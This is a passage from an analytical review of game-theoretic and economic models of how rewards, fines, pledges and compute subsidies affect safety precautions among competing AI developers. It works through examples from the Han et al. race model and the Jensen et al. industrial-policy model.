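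Rewards also have advantages unrelated to this rule. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, a law review article by Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, argues that they can be better when the lawmaker doesn't know what to expect from each person. For example, governments use copyright to reward people who compose music, and don't fine everyone else for failing to. Similarly, a prize for inventing a better way to test models would work better than fining developers who don't invent one, because the government doesn't know which of them could have. The article also argues for rewards when the law demands much more from a few people than from everyone else, as when a highway takes some families' land. Frontier developers would also face unusually heavy demands, but they are rich and they create the risk, so they have a weaker claim to compensation than those families do.

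It can also be better for only some developers to comply. If a precaution is worth 100 to society but costs one developer 90 and another 110, only the first should take it. If a penalty applies to both and is large enough to persuade the first, the second must either pay the penalty or take the precaution at a net loss of 10. A reward of 91 persuades the first developer without affecting the second.

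### First carrot, then stick

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) examines how an institution should split a fixed budget between rewards and penalties. Groups of players play a public goods game, and the institution has a set amount to spend on each group. It divides one part equally among the contributors as rewards and uses the rest to penalise the free riders equally. The share it spends on rewards can change as contributing becomes more common.

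The best policy is to spend the whole budget on rewards until contributors reach a certain share of the population, then spend it all on penalties. The threshold is 50% if rewards and penalties are equally efficient, and lower if penalties are more efficient. It does not depend on the size of the budget or how productive the project is. The policy switches because a fixed sum has more effect on each person when it is divided among fewer people. With 30 tokens and two contributors among ten players, the institution can give each contributor 15 or take 3.75 from each of the other eight. With eight contributors, it can give each of them only 3.75 but take 15 from each of the other two.

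Neither method works as well alone. With moderate budgets, pure rewards produce a stable mixture of contributors and free riders, because each new contributor dilutes the reward. Pure penalties protect cooperation that already exists but can't create it, because they spread too thinly over a population of free riders. In the main example, groups have five members, contributing costs 1, and the project doubles the money, so a free rider gains 0.6. From the model's equations, the institution needs the following budget per group member:

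| Policy | To get from no cooperation to full cooperation | To protect full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Penalties only | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Rewards, then penalties | About 0.31 | 0.12 |

The combined policy is hardest to sustain at the halfway point because the institution must spread its money over the most people there, whichever way it spends it. The policy therefore needs 0.31 at that point and less everywhere else.

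The policies differ much more in total cost than in budget. In simulations with 10,000 players, Chen and colleagues found that restoring full cooperation after one player defected cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the combined policy, because under rewards the institution had to keep paying thousands of contributors to bring back one defector. Establishing cooperation in the first place cost about as much with penalties as with rewards, or slightly more, and substantially less with the combined policy.

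In another version of the model, players are placed on a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours and the institution responds to each neighbourhood separately. Rewards first produced scattered groups of contributors, and penalties then expanded those groups until they covered the grid. The three policies ranked the same with smaller populations, different ways of copying, and mistakes by players or by the institution. A gradual policy, in which the share of the budget spent on rewards equalled the share of players contributing, did worse than switching suddenly from rewards to penalties. This isn't surprising, since the gradual policy spends the most on rewards when they are split among the most players.

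Chen and colleagues suggest that a leader introducing an unpopular rule might reward volunteers first, then make the rule mandatory once most people follow it. A government could do the same with a safety standard, paying early adopters and later fining the holdouts. But the enormous savings in the simulations come largely from the size of the population, because the gap between rewards and penalties grows in proportion to the number of players. Roughly scaling it down from 10,000 players to ten developers leaves a ratio between 1 and 100. The combined policy may still be cheaper for an industry of that size, but the simulations don't establish by how much.

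### Why the cheapest scheme may not be the best

A government that minimises its spending may leave society worse off overall. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) defines welfare as the population's total earnings minus the institution's spending. It compares the reward that maximises welfare with the reward that achieves a desired level of cooperation at the lowest cost.

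Whether the reward that is best for welfare also keeps the institution's costs low depends on how much each dollar spent is worth to the complier who receives it. If it is worth exactly a dollar, the reward is a pure transfer. In simulations of this case, the reward that was best for welfare also maximised cooperation and sat at a low point of the cost curve, provided that players responded strongly enough to earnings. If some of the dollar is lost to administration, the goals of high welfare and low cost diverge slightly. If a dollar of spending is worth more than a dollar to the recipient, the goals conflict completely, because welfare keeps rising with the reward while the cheapest policy is to pay as little as possible.

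A reward could be worth more than it costs if, for example, a government lent out computers that would otherwise sit idle, but the idle computers would soon run out. The result that welfare keeps rising as subsidies grow holds only if the millionth dollar is as productive as the first, so it supports using up cheap opportunities rather than offering unlimited subsidies.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, adds penalties. The reward that maximises welfare is either zero or, when players respond strongly to earnings, close to the earnings gap divided by the efficiency of the reward. With a gap of 12 and an efficiency of 0.8, that is about 15. A similar rule holds for penalties, but the best penalty is often zero. To find a case where it was positive, Nguyen and colleagues chose a game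 in which the benefit of cooperating is 25 times its cost.

They also derive the exact condition under which rewards produce at least as much welfare as equally strong penalties at every level of spending. With ten players and equally efficient rewards and penalties, the condition holds if efficiency is at least about 0.13, meaning that about 13 cents of each dollar spent on rewards reach the recipient. Penalties can produce more welfare when they are more efficient than rewards. In one simulation with 100 players and a reward efficiency of 0.3, rewards were better at every level of spending when penalty efficiency was 0.45, but penalties were better at intermediate levels when it was 0.6.

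Three modelling choices make these results more favourable to rewards. The model treats the amount that a violator loses as gone, so a fine of 10 that costs 10 to enforce lowers welfare by 20. If the fine goes to the treasury, welfare falls by only 10. The model also counts costs only while compliers and non-compliers coexist, so it leaves out the expense of rewarding a fully compliant industry year after year. Finally, welfare includes only the players. If precautions protect millions of bystanders, their benefits could easily be 25 times their costs, and a positive penalty can be best in such cases. The general warning that a government shouldn't judge a scheme only by its budget or the number of compliers still seems right, but the ranking of rewards over penalties doesn't carry over to fines on AI companies.

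### When the players are a few large firms

Players in these models copy others who currently earn well. Large companies look ahead, which can make the switching rule fail. Suppose there are ten developers, compliance costs each of them 12, and the government pays each complier 12.5 until five developers comply, when it stops the rewards and fines the others 12.5 each. Four developers comply and earn a net 0.5 each. If a fifth joins, the rewards stop and it loses 12, but if it stays out, it loses nothing. The other five face the same choice, so the industry can remain stuck at four compliers indefinitely, even though full compliance would also be stable once reached.

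The government can avoid this by switching from rewards to fines on a fixed date. No developer can then postpone the fines by delaying compliance, and those that comply early collect rewards in the meantime. But the government must be ready to reward all ten developers if they all comply before the deadline, so it saves less by switching.

Another way to combine rewards and penalties is to pay the rewards out of the fines, as in schemes that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest discuss. With a fine of 12.5 and three compliers among ten developers, the seven violators pay 87.5 in total and each complier receives about 29. With eight compliers, each receives about 3. When all ten comply, nobody pays or receives anything, but a developer that stopped complying would still lose 12.5. The incentive is strongest when few comply, which is when it matters most for a new standard, and the government has no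 financial reason to cheat either side. But the government needs the power to impose fines from the first day. A government that lacks this power, or expects years of litigation before it collects anything, would have to pay for the early rewards itself.

When firms can choose whether to join an agreement, penalties can also be less effective than rewards. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models pairs of firms that share a market and do best by adopting different technologies. Before choosing, they can sign an agreement to do so. An institution with a fixed budget can spend part of it on rewarding firms that sign, and the rest either on rewarding those that keep the agreement or on penalising those that break it. In simulations with 100 players, rewards produced more coordination than penalties at every budget, especially small ones.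 In one version with rewards, coordination fell almost to zero when most of the budget went to rewarding firms for signing, which left little for rewarding those that kept the agreement.

A firm in this model can avoid every penalty by not signing, and Ogbo and colleagues cite earlier research in which sanctions discouraged participation. The result is therefore relevant to voluntary safety pledges, because companies may make fewer pledges if a government punishes broken ones. It is much less relevant to a law that no developer can opt out of.

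The number of developers that comply is also a poor measure of safety when some pose more risk than others. Five of ten developers might comply while the one with the most capable model doesn't, and the industry would still count as half compliant under the switching rule. Duong and colleagues assume that the institution knows exactly how many players comply, but that number wouldn't show which ones pose the most risk. A better rule would weight each developer by its risk, which the government would have to estimate.

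Differences between developers also affect the cost of rewards and fines. Suppose compliance costs nine developers 12 each and the leader 60, because the leader has the most to lose by slowing down. A uniform reward large enough to persuade the leader costs 600, although the precautions cost only 168 in total. A uniform fine of 60 would persuade all ten without anyone paying it. A government could offer the leader a special reward, but it would then pay the most to the company that threatened to be the least careful, and other developers might learn to make the same threat. This problem doesn't arise in the models because every player has the same compliance cost.

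## A race model in which developers reward or punish each other

In the models so far, compliance costs a developer a fixed amount. In a race, the cost depends on its rivals, because a careful developer can lose the whole market to a careless one. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using a model in which developers compete to be first and can go faster by skipping precautions. The developers themselves reward or punish each other.

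### How the race works

The basic race comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers each need *W* steps to reach a goal, such as dominating a market with AI. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. They also earn a little from intermediate products, but in a short race the prize is so large that this income hardly matters.

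A disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe developer has earned. The probability of a disaster is *p* for a developer that skips precautions in every round, and half that for one that skips them half the time. In the simplest version, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Developers from a large population race in pairs. They tend to copy those that earn more, by the same rule as in the budget models above. Occasionally, a developer picks a strategy at random.

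The model counts earnings per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. The main simulations use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and an unsafe speed of 1.5. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, which is 50 per round each. Two unsafe developers share it after about 67 rounds, which is 75 each if no disaster happens. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, or 150 per round, and the safe one gets nothing. Allowing for disasters and ignoring the small income along the way, the average earnings per round are:

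| Disaster risk *p* | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

### Three zones of risk

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when *B*/(2*W*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to

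*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 0.33. But developers may not end up safe just because they would all be better off that way. In a large population, copying favours the strategy that earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer earns *B*/(2*W*) against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*) × *sB*/*W* and (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*). Adding up each side, safety spreads when

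*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

which is 0.78 at the same speed.

When the risk is above 0.78, developers become safe without incentives. When it is below 0.33, they become unsafe and are better off for it, because the speed is worth the risk. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where all would be better off safe but competition leads them to develop unsafely. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers earn 50 each, but either could earn 60 by developing unsafely while the other stays safe, and if both are unsafe they earn 30 each. Incentives are useful only in this zone. Han and colleagues describe suppressing fast development below 0.33 as over-regulation.

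In part of the dilemma zone, a developer has no incentive to be unsafe if its rival is safe. At a risk of 0.7, for example, it would earn 45 by being unsafe against a safe rival and 50 by staying safe. Unsafe development still spreads, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns nothing. At risks between about 0.67 and 0.78, convincing each developer that the other is being careful might therefore be enough to keep both safe.

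The thresholds move with the speed advantage:

| Unsafe speed *s* | Dilemma zone begins | Dilemma zone ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The zone is widest when skipping precautions saves very little time, because the competition is winner-takes-all and a developer that is barely faster still collects the entire prize.

*To regulate or not* finds that the dilemma zone grows with the number of racers, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe. If every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the upper threshold for five developers at a speed of 1.5 is about 0.94. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

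In the same paper's model, unsafe developers have some chance of being caught and losing their income for that round. In a short race, this changes almost nothing. With the usual parameter values, a round's product income is at most 2.4, while the prize is worth up to 150 per round. An ordinary fine based on current sales may therefore be far too small if the developer expects to win something much larger. When the prize is very distant, current income matters more than the prize, the chance of detection matters more than speed, and developers can even be more cautious than is good for them.

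### Punishing unsafe rivals

In their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues add a punisher, which always takes precautions and slows down any rival that didn't take them in the previous round. Punishing a rival also reduces the punisher's own speed. The punishments they have in mind include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, and refusing to collaborate.

Suppose first that both sides lose the same amount of speed, *d*. If *d* is at least *s*, neither makes progress, so nobody wins. An unsafe developer then gets nothing from racing a punisher, and copying favours punishers throughout the dilemma zone.

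If *d* is smaller than *s*, the unsafe developer still wins, but late. It covers *s* steps in the first round and *s* − *d* in each round after that, so the race lasts

*r* = (*W* − *d*)/(*s* − *d*) rounds.

With a loss of 1.125, the unsafe developer's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.375, and the race takes about 264 rounds instead of 67. The prize is then worth 38 per round instead of 150. The punisher does even worse, since its own speed falls from 1 to −0.125 and it slides backwards. But two punishers who race each other have nobody to punish and earn 50 each. Copying therefore favours punishers over unsafe developers when 50 is greater than (1 − *p*) × (75 + 38), or when the risk is above about 0.56. The general condition is

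*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

The 2020 preprint by Han, Pereira and colleagues gives the last term as 2*Wr*, and the published article appears to repeat the error. The term should be 2*W*/*r*, as in the preceding line of algebra. The limiting cases also require this, because the threshold should be 1 − 1/(3*s*) with no punishment and fall to 1 − 1/*s* as *d* approaches *s*. With 2*Wr*, the threshold in the example would be above 0.9999 and punishment would be useless. The condition is also easier to meet when *r* is large, not when it is small as both versions state, so their advice to slow unsafe rivals as much as possible is still right.

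Punishment is much stronger if it slows the punisher less than the target. Suppose it reduces the unsafe developer's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the punisher's by only 0.3, to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race, and copying favours punishers at every level of risk, including zero. At a risk of 0.1, this pushes developers towards earning 50 per round when they could have earned 67.5. This over-regulation results from the same efficiency that makes punishment so useful in the dilemma zone.

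Even strong punishment doesn't eliminate unsafe development permanently. Once every developer is safe, punishers earn exactly as much as safe developers that never punish, so the non-punishers can spread by chance. Unsafe developers can then exploit them, and the cycle starts again.

Punishment is also hard to get started if it slows the punisher as much as the target. In that case, at a risk of 0.6, a lone punisher among unsafe developers earns roughly nothing, while they earn 30 each from racing one another. In the model, enough punishers eventually appear by chance to take over, but a real company with a board and shareholders would probably not volunteer to go first.

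### Rewarding safe rivals

A rewarder also always takes precautions, but it speeds up safe rivals instead of slowing unsafe ones. It could do this by sharing knowledge or lending staff. If a reward costs the giver *x* steps per round and gives the recipient *y*, two rewarders that help each other both move at a speed of 1 + *y* − *x*. Copying favours them over unsafe developers when

*p* > 1 − (1 + *y* − *x*)/(3*s*).

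If a reward slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, *x* and *y* cancel out and the threshold is still 0.78. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, two developers who reward each other both move at a speed of 2.5 and earn 125 each per round, and the threshold drops to 0.44.

Rewarders have a worse problem with free riders than punishers do. In this example, if a safe developer accepts help from a rewarder but gives none, it moves at a speed of 4, wins the prize alone and earns 400 per round. Safe free riders therefore soon replace rewarders, and in the dilemma zone unsafe developers then replace the free riders. Rewarders are rare in the simulations at any one time, but they help because they can replace unsafe developers, which allows safe free riders to spread.

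These are the thresholds at a speed of 1.5:

| Incentive | Speed lost by the giver | Effect on the rival's speed | Copying favours the giver over unsafe developers when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Punishment | 1.125 | −1.125 | 0.56 |
| Punishment | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| Punishment | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.78 |
| Reward | 1.5 | +3 | 0.44 |

Punishment works over a wider range than reward because it can help even when it hurts both sides equally. In the simulations, it reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as well as reward, except when incentives had a high cost and an even larger effect. For example, with a cost of 1.5, an effect of 3 and a risk of 0.75, reward left less unsafe development, even though punishment of that size has the lower threshold. The thresholds show only whether developers who give incentives can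 displace unsafe ones, but the population's behaviour also depends on who then displaces the givers.

Rewards never caused over-regulation in the simulations. When the risk is low, safe developers who don't reward others replace the rewarders, and unsafe developers then replace those safe developers. This is the best outcome for everybody in the race, so rewards are harmless at low risk partly because rewarders are so easily replaced. When Han and colleagues put punishers and rewarders in the same population, the punishers displaced the rewarders, and the results looked much like those with punishment alone.

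### What to do when the risk is unknown

Han and colleagues conclude from these results that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, because they do no damage if the risk turns out to be low. Penalties may work better if people know early on that the risk is high, as with new aircraft or medical products. They connect this advice to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, by which time it is hard to control.

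As in the first-carrot-then-stick policy, the institution starts with rewards and then switches to penalties. But here it switches once it learns that the risk is high, however many players comply, whereas under that policy it switches once enough of them comply.

I think the argument is weaker than it first looks. Suppose a regulator believes the risk is either 0.1 or 0.6, and can impose a penalty strong enough to make every developer safe. The penalty lowers each developer's earnings by 17.5 per round if the risk is 0.1, and raises them by 20 if it is 0.6, so it is better than doing nothing if the chance of the higher risk is above about 47%. Earnings from unsafe development fall in a straight line as the risk rises, so only the average of the regulator's estimates, weighted by their probabilities, matters. If that average is above 0.33, enforcing safety is better than leaving the race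 alone, even though the regulator might be over-regulating.

A reward that worked at 0.6 and did nothing at 0.1 would be better still. But such a reward must be worth clearly more than it costs, and a regulator may not have one. Uncertainty about the risk favours rewards over penalties only when the rewards meet that condition. Han later accepted, in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), that neither simple sanctions nor simple rewards could fully solve the problem when data on risk are scarce.

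### How much depends on the assumptions

The disaster in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk. *To regulate or not* reports that sharing the damage among the racers leaves the zones of a short race unchanged, but neither version includes harm to bystanders. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers together earn 135 per round and two safe ones earn 100, so unsafe development looks better. But if each race has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that also harms bystanders, safe development is better for society when the harm is more than about 2.3 times the prize. The harm from the catastrophes that people worry about with frontier AI could easily be that large, in which case penalties that the model counts as over-regulation would be justified.

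The low-risk zone also depends on counting earnings per round. This makes sense if developers run one race after another, because finishing early lets them start the next. If there is only one race and its prize is worth the same whenever somebody wins it, two unsafe developers gain nothing by both going faster, because they share the same prize as two safe ones and might lose it. The dilemma zone would then run from almost zero to 0.67, whatever the speed advantage. Real cases lie in between, since people do benefit from getting a useful technology sooner. But the more a race resembles a single contest for a lasting lead, the smaller the risk of over-regulation.

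*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for leaving out users, institutions and social pressure, and for concentrating on winner-takes-all races when several AI products might coexist. If a careful developer can keep part of the market, it no longer risks getting nothing, so the dilemma should be milder.

The biggest obstacle to applying the model is probably that it treats a reward as extra speed. The only rewards that work make safe developers faster overall. In the successful example, two safe developers move at 2.5, while unsafe ones move at 1.5. The reward removes the trade-off between safety and speed, so it's unsurprising that safety does well. A tax credit or public contract might increase a developer's speed much less. Free computing power is closer to the reward in the model, but in the model the risk of disaster depends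 only on skipped precautions, not on speed. If faster progress is dangerous even with precautions, because safety research can't keep up, such a reward could increase the risk while improving compliance.

Finally, these incentives come from competitors. A government doesn't lose a race by punishing somebody, so it avoids the problem of the lone punisher. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), which models a more general cooperation game, adds that rival strategies can't outcompete an institution outside the game. This removes two of the weaknesses above: punishers no longer gradually disappear once everybody is safe, and free riders can't drive out the source of rewards. However, being outside the race doesn't help a government determine how high the risk is.

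### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests both an outside institution and a way around the missing information. An institution that slows every unsafe developer still over-regulates when risk is low. For instance, if it cuts unsafe developers' speed from 1.5 to 0.5, they move at half the speed of safe ones, and skipping precautions gives them no advantage at any level of risk.

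The alternative is to let each developer choose, before a race, whether to offer a safety pledge, which binds only if both agree. If a developer pledges and then acts unsafely, its rival or the institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty for acting unsafely.

The agreement works even though a reckless developer can refuse to sign, because developers that pledge also skip precautions if their rival won't sign. An unsafe refuser therefore can't exploit them. At a risk of 0.6, it earns 30 against them, while two developers that sign and keep their word earn 50 each, less any cost of making the agreement. The refuser could still earn 60 against a developer that takes precautions without pledging, though copying disfavors such developers at that risk, as it does in the basic race. At a risk of 0.1, refusing earns 67.5 and signing earns 50, so developers stay out.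 If making the agreement costs nothing, signing starts to earn more than refusing at a risk of exactly 1 − 1/*s*, the point where safety becomes better for both developers. Developers therefore make the correct choice without the regulator needing to know the risk.

In the simulations, pledges reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone and avoided over-regulation below it, whether peers or an institution did the punishing. Punishment still had to be effective, because otherwise some developers signed and cheated. This result is more hopeful than that of Ogbo and colleagues' model, where firms could escape penalties by not signing. But in this model, if a developer refuses to sign, rivals that were willing to sign no longer restrain themselves.

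That threat is hard to recommend for frontier AI. It requires careful developers to become careless whenever a rival refuses, which may be fair to the rival but endangers bystanders. Developers would also sort themselves properly only if they knew their own risk and cared about it as much as society does. The analysis also covers only pairs of developers. In a group of five, one refusal might release the other four from their promises, unless the agreement let them continue without the fifth.

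### Do people race this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who ran such a race in pairs. Unsafe development again moved at 1.5 times the safe speed, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability of this loss reached its maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, only if the player was unsafe in every round.

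The planned comparison found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups in how often they chose unsafe development. Players responded more to each other. When a player had just played safe and was level with their rival, their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests found no significant differences, and the patterns don't prove cause and effect, so the findings need to be replicated.

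If these findings hold up, they are evidence against treating the thresholds as settings that reliably produce a given behavior. The 2021 paper found that adding developers that copy their rival's last move made no difference to a short race, yet people seem to do something like this. Increasing an already severe expected loss may also have less effect than the formulas suggest, at least when a player sees a rival pulling ahead. However, the experiment offered no rewards or punishments, and the players were individuals in a short game rather than companies with years to plan.

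It also covered only two-player races. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game with up to five players, but the effect of group size varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what five rival companies would do.

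## Models of subsidies, compute access and fines for competing AI firms

In the race models, a reward makes a safe developer faster. But most real subsidies would pay for something that a developer can use to make its systems either safer or more capable, and competition pushes developers towards capability. Several economic models of this choice give different results for when a subsidy or a minimum standard helps, mostly because they use different assumptions about how other companies respond.

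### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 beats a rival with 1 three times out of four. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, which costs every developer something. Performance and safety follow these formulas:

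performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A developer's safety is the odds against it causing a disaster. A safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of not causing one. In the main version, every developer can cause a disaster, so a race between two developers with a safety of 9 ends without one 81% of the time. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable.

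Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with a safety of 9 buys four times as much compute for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety spending would also double its safety, but the higher performance divides that by 2^θ. If θ is 0.5, safety rises to 12.7. If θ is 1, it stays at 9, and if θ is 1.5, it falls to 6.4.

Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more for both purposes, so its effect depends on the same comparison. When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. For example, take two developers with α and β of 0.5, θ of 1.5, an *A* of 10 and a *B* of 1. The prize is worth 1, and each developer loses 1 if there is a disaster. Solving the model for a compute price of 1 gives a 10.9% chance of disaster. Halving the price for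 both developers raises the chance to 11.6%, and doubling the price lowers it to 10.1%.

Whether a government should want cheap compute therefore depends on θ, but there is little evidence about θ. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, notes that if safety research needs a growing share of compute as systems improve, raising the price of compute is one way to get the benefits of slower development.

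### Subsidising one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one developer. In the example above, this has the following effects:

| Price the favoured developer pays | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 10.9% |
| One half | 57% | 11.1% |
| One tenth | 71% | 10.6% |
| One hundredth | 84% | 8.3% |
| One thousandth | 91% | 5.7% |

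Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes. A modest subsidy slightly increases the risk, because the favoured developer builds a more capable system and its safety doesn't keep up. With an enormous subsidy, the other developer can hardly compete, so the favoured one no longer needs to put so much into performance and can reach a high level of safety.

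In the table, a 90% discount barely changes the risk, so "large enough" may be impractically large. The result also requires a prize of fixed size. If a more capable system is worth more even without competition, the favoured developer has a reason to keep increasing capability after its rival has fallen behind. The government would also create a near-monopoly, whose drawbacks the model leaves out.

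With a smaller budget, it matters who receives the subsidy. If safety gets harder fairly quickly as performance rises, subsidising the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because it widens the gap between them and relieves the pressure on the leader. Subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners on safety. If safety gets harder very quickly, subsidising neither is safest. If it gets harder only slowly, both developers are willing to invest in safety anyway, and subsidising the weaker one can be better because it then doesn't have to cut corners to keep up.

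### Why backing the more careful developer can backfire

It seems obvious that a government should favour the developer that cares more about safety. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post from the same project, finds that this is often wrong when the careful developer differs only in how costly it thinks a disaster would be. The example below shows why. One developer thinks a disaster would cost it as much as the prize is worth, and the other thinks it would cost twice as much. θ is now 1, so changing the price for both would have no effect. (The overall level of risk isn't comparable with the last table, because the units of performance are arbitrary.)

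| Who pays half price | Risk from the less careful developer | Risk from the more careful developer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.6% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| The more careful one | 8.8% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| The less careful one | 8.2% | 6.6% | 14.2% |

When the careful developer gets the discount, the less careful one shifts spending from safety to performance to keep up, and this outweighs the careful developer's improvement in safety. When the less careful developer gets the discount, it gains a lead and faces less pressure to compete. The careful developer doesn't respond by taking more risk, because it is too worried about a disaster.

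The differences in the table are small, but their direction is a reason not to choose subsidy recipients by reputation. The effect of such a subsidy is also hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues found that favouring the more worried developer could be better or worse depending on nearly every other number in the model.

They reach a more intuitive result when the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy spends almost nothing on precautions, so subsidising its competitor is better. Suppose the careful developer's system would be safe 95% of the time and the reckless one's 50%, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Raising the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 65% then raises the chance of a safe outcome from 72.5% to about 79%, if neither developer changes its precautions. When their beliefs are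 closer together, the less careful developer's reaction can outweigh this benefit.

The usual summary is that subsidising a slightly safer developer may hurt but subsidising a much safer one helps. This fails if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, and it depends on what makes the developer safer. In one set of examples in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the careful developer was also the more productive one. Widening the gap in how much the two developers feared a disaster then reduced the number of cases in which it was better to favour the careful one. A government would have to know which company is more careful and why.

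Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their model algebraically, so they tested each claim by computing the outcome for many combinations of numbers. The claims may have exceptions among the combinations they didn't try.

### Attaching conditions to the money

A government can offer all developers the same conditional incentive instead of choosing between them. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises a follow-up by the same group, compares a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research, a subsidy for developers that an auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold, and a penalty for those that miss it. All three generally promote safety better than an unconditional compute subsidy. The subsidy for certified developers and the penalty can also be much more effective than the safety-only subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they achieve.

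The equations of the 2023 model suggest why. The next table compares a subsidy that halves the price of compute for safety with a fine just large enough to make both developers meet a threshold. It assumes that the two developers are identical, that each thinks a disaster would cost as much as the prize is worth, and that θ is again 1.

| Policy | Compute spent on performance (no policy = 100) | Chance of disaster | Subsidy or fine per developer, as a share of the prize | Each developer's expected profit, as a share of the prize |
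|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16.7% | – | 14.6% |
| Half-price compute for safety | 121 | 14.2% | 4.7% subsidy | 18.0% |
| Threshold at the same level of safety | 84 | 14.2% | 0.4% fine, which nobody pays | 18.0% |
| Stricter threshold | 15 | 5.0% | 12.5% fine, which nobody pays | 30.6% |

Under the safety-only subsidy, each developer cuts its own safety spending by 13% and buys more compute for performance. The subsidy intensifies the race because a lower risk of disaster makes winning more valuable. A threshold eases the race by making it more expensive, since any developer that wants more performance must also buy more safety to stay above the line.

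A cash reward for passing would work as well as the fine, but at the stricter threshold, rewarding both developers would cost the government a quarter of the prize.

The fine also leaves the developers better off, because neither has to be careful while the other is not. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* points out that developers may even prefer a harsher penalty if a milder one would not restrain their competitors.

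An auditor should judge how safe a developer will be once it has the subsidy, rather than how safe it was before. This prevents a careful company from collecting the subsidy and then becoming careless. It also lets a company with a poor record qualify by improving, which gives it less reason to respond to a rival's subsidy by taking more risk.

### How the number of competitors changes the answer

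All the examples so far have two developers, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number. Firms in its model split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, which increases the risk that AGI ends in disaster.

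In the model, each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI unless the number of firms exceeds a critical level, beyond which each expects to lose but races anyway. Suppose the prize is worth 100, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With three equally matched firms, each has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize that survives 80% of the time. That chance is worth about 27, so after subtracting the expected loss of 20, each firm expects to gain about 7. With five firms, each expects to lose 4. But if one of the five withdraws and the chance of disaster falls only to 19%, that firm expects to lose 19. It therefore stays in the race, even though all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

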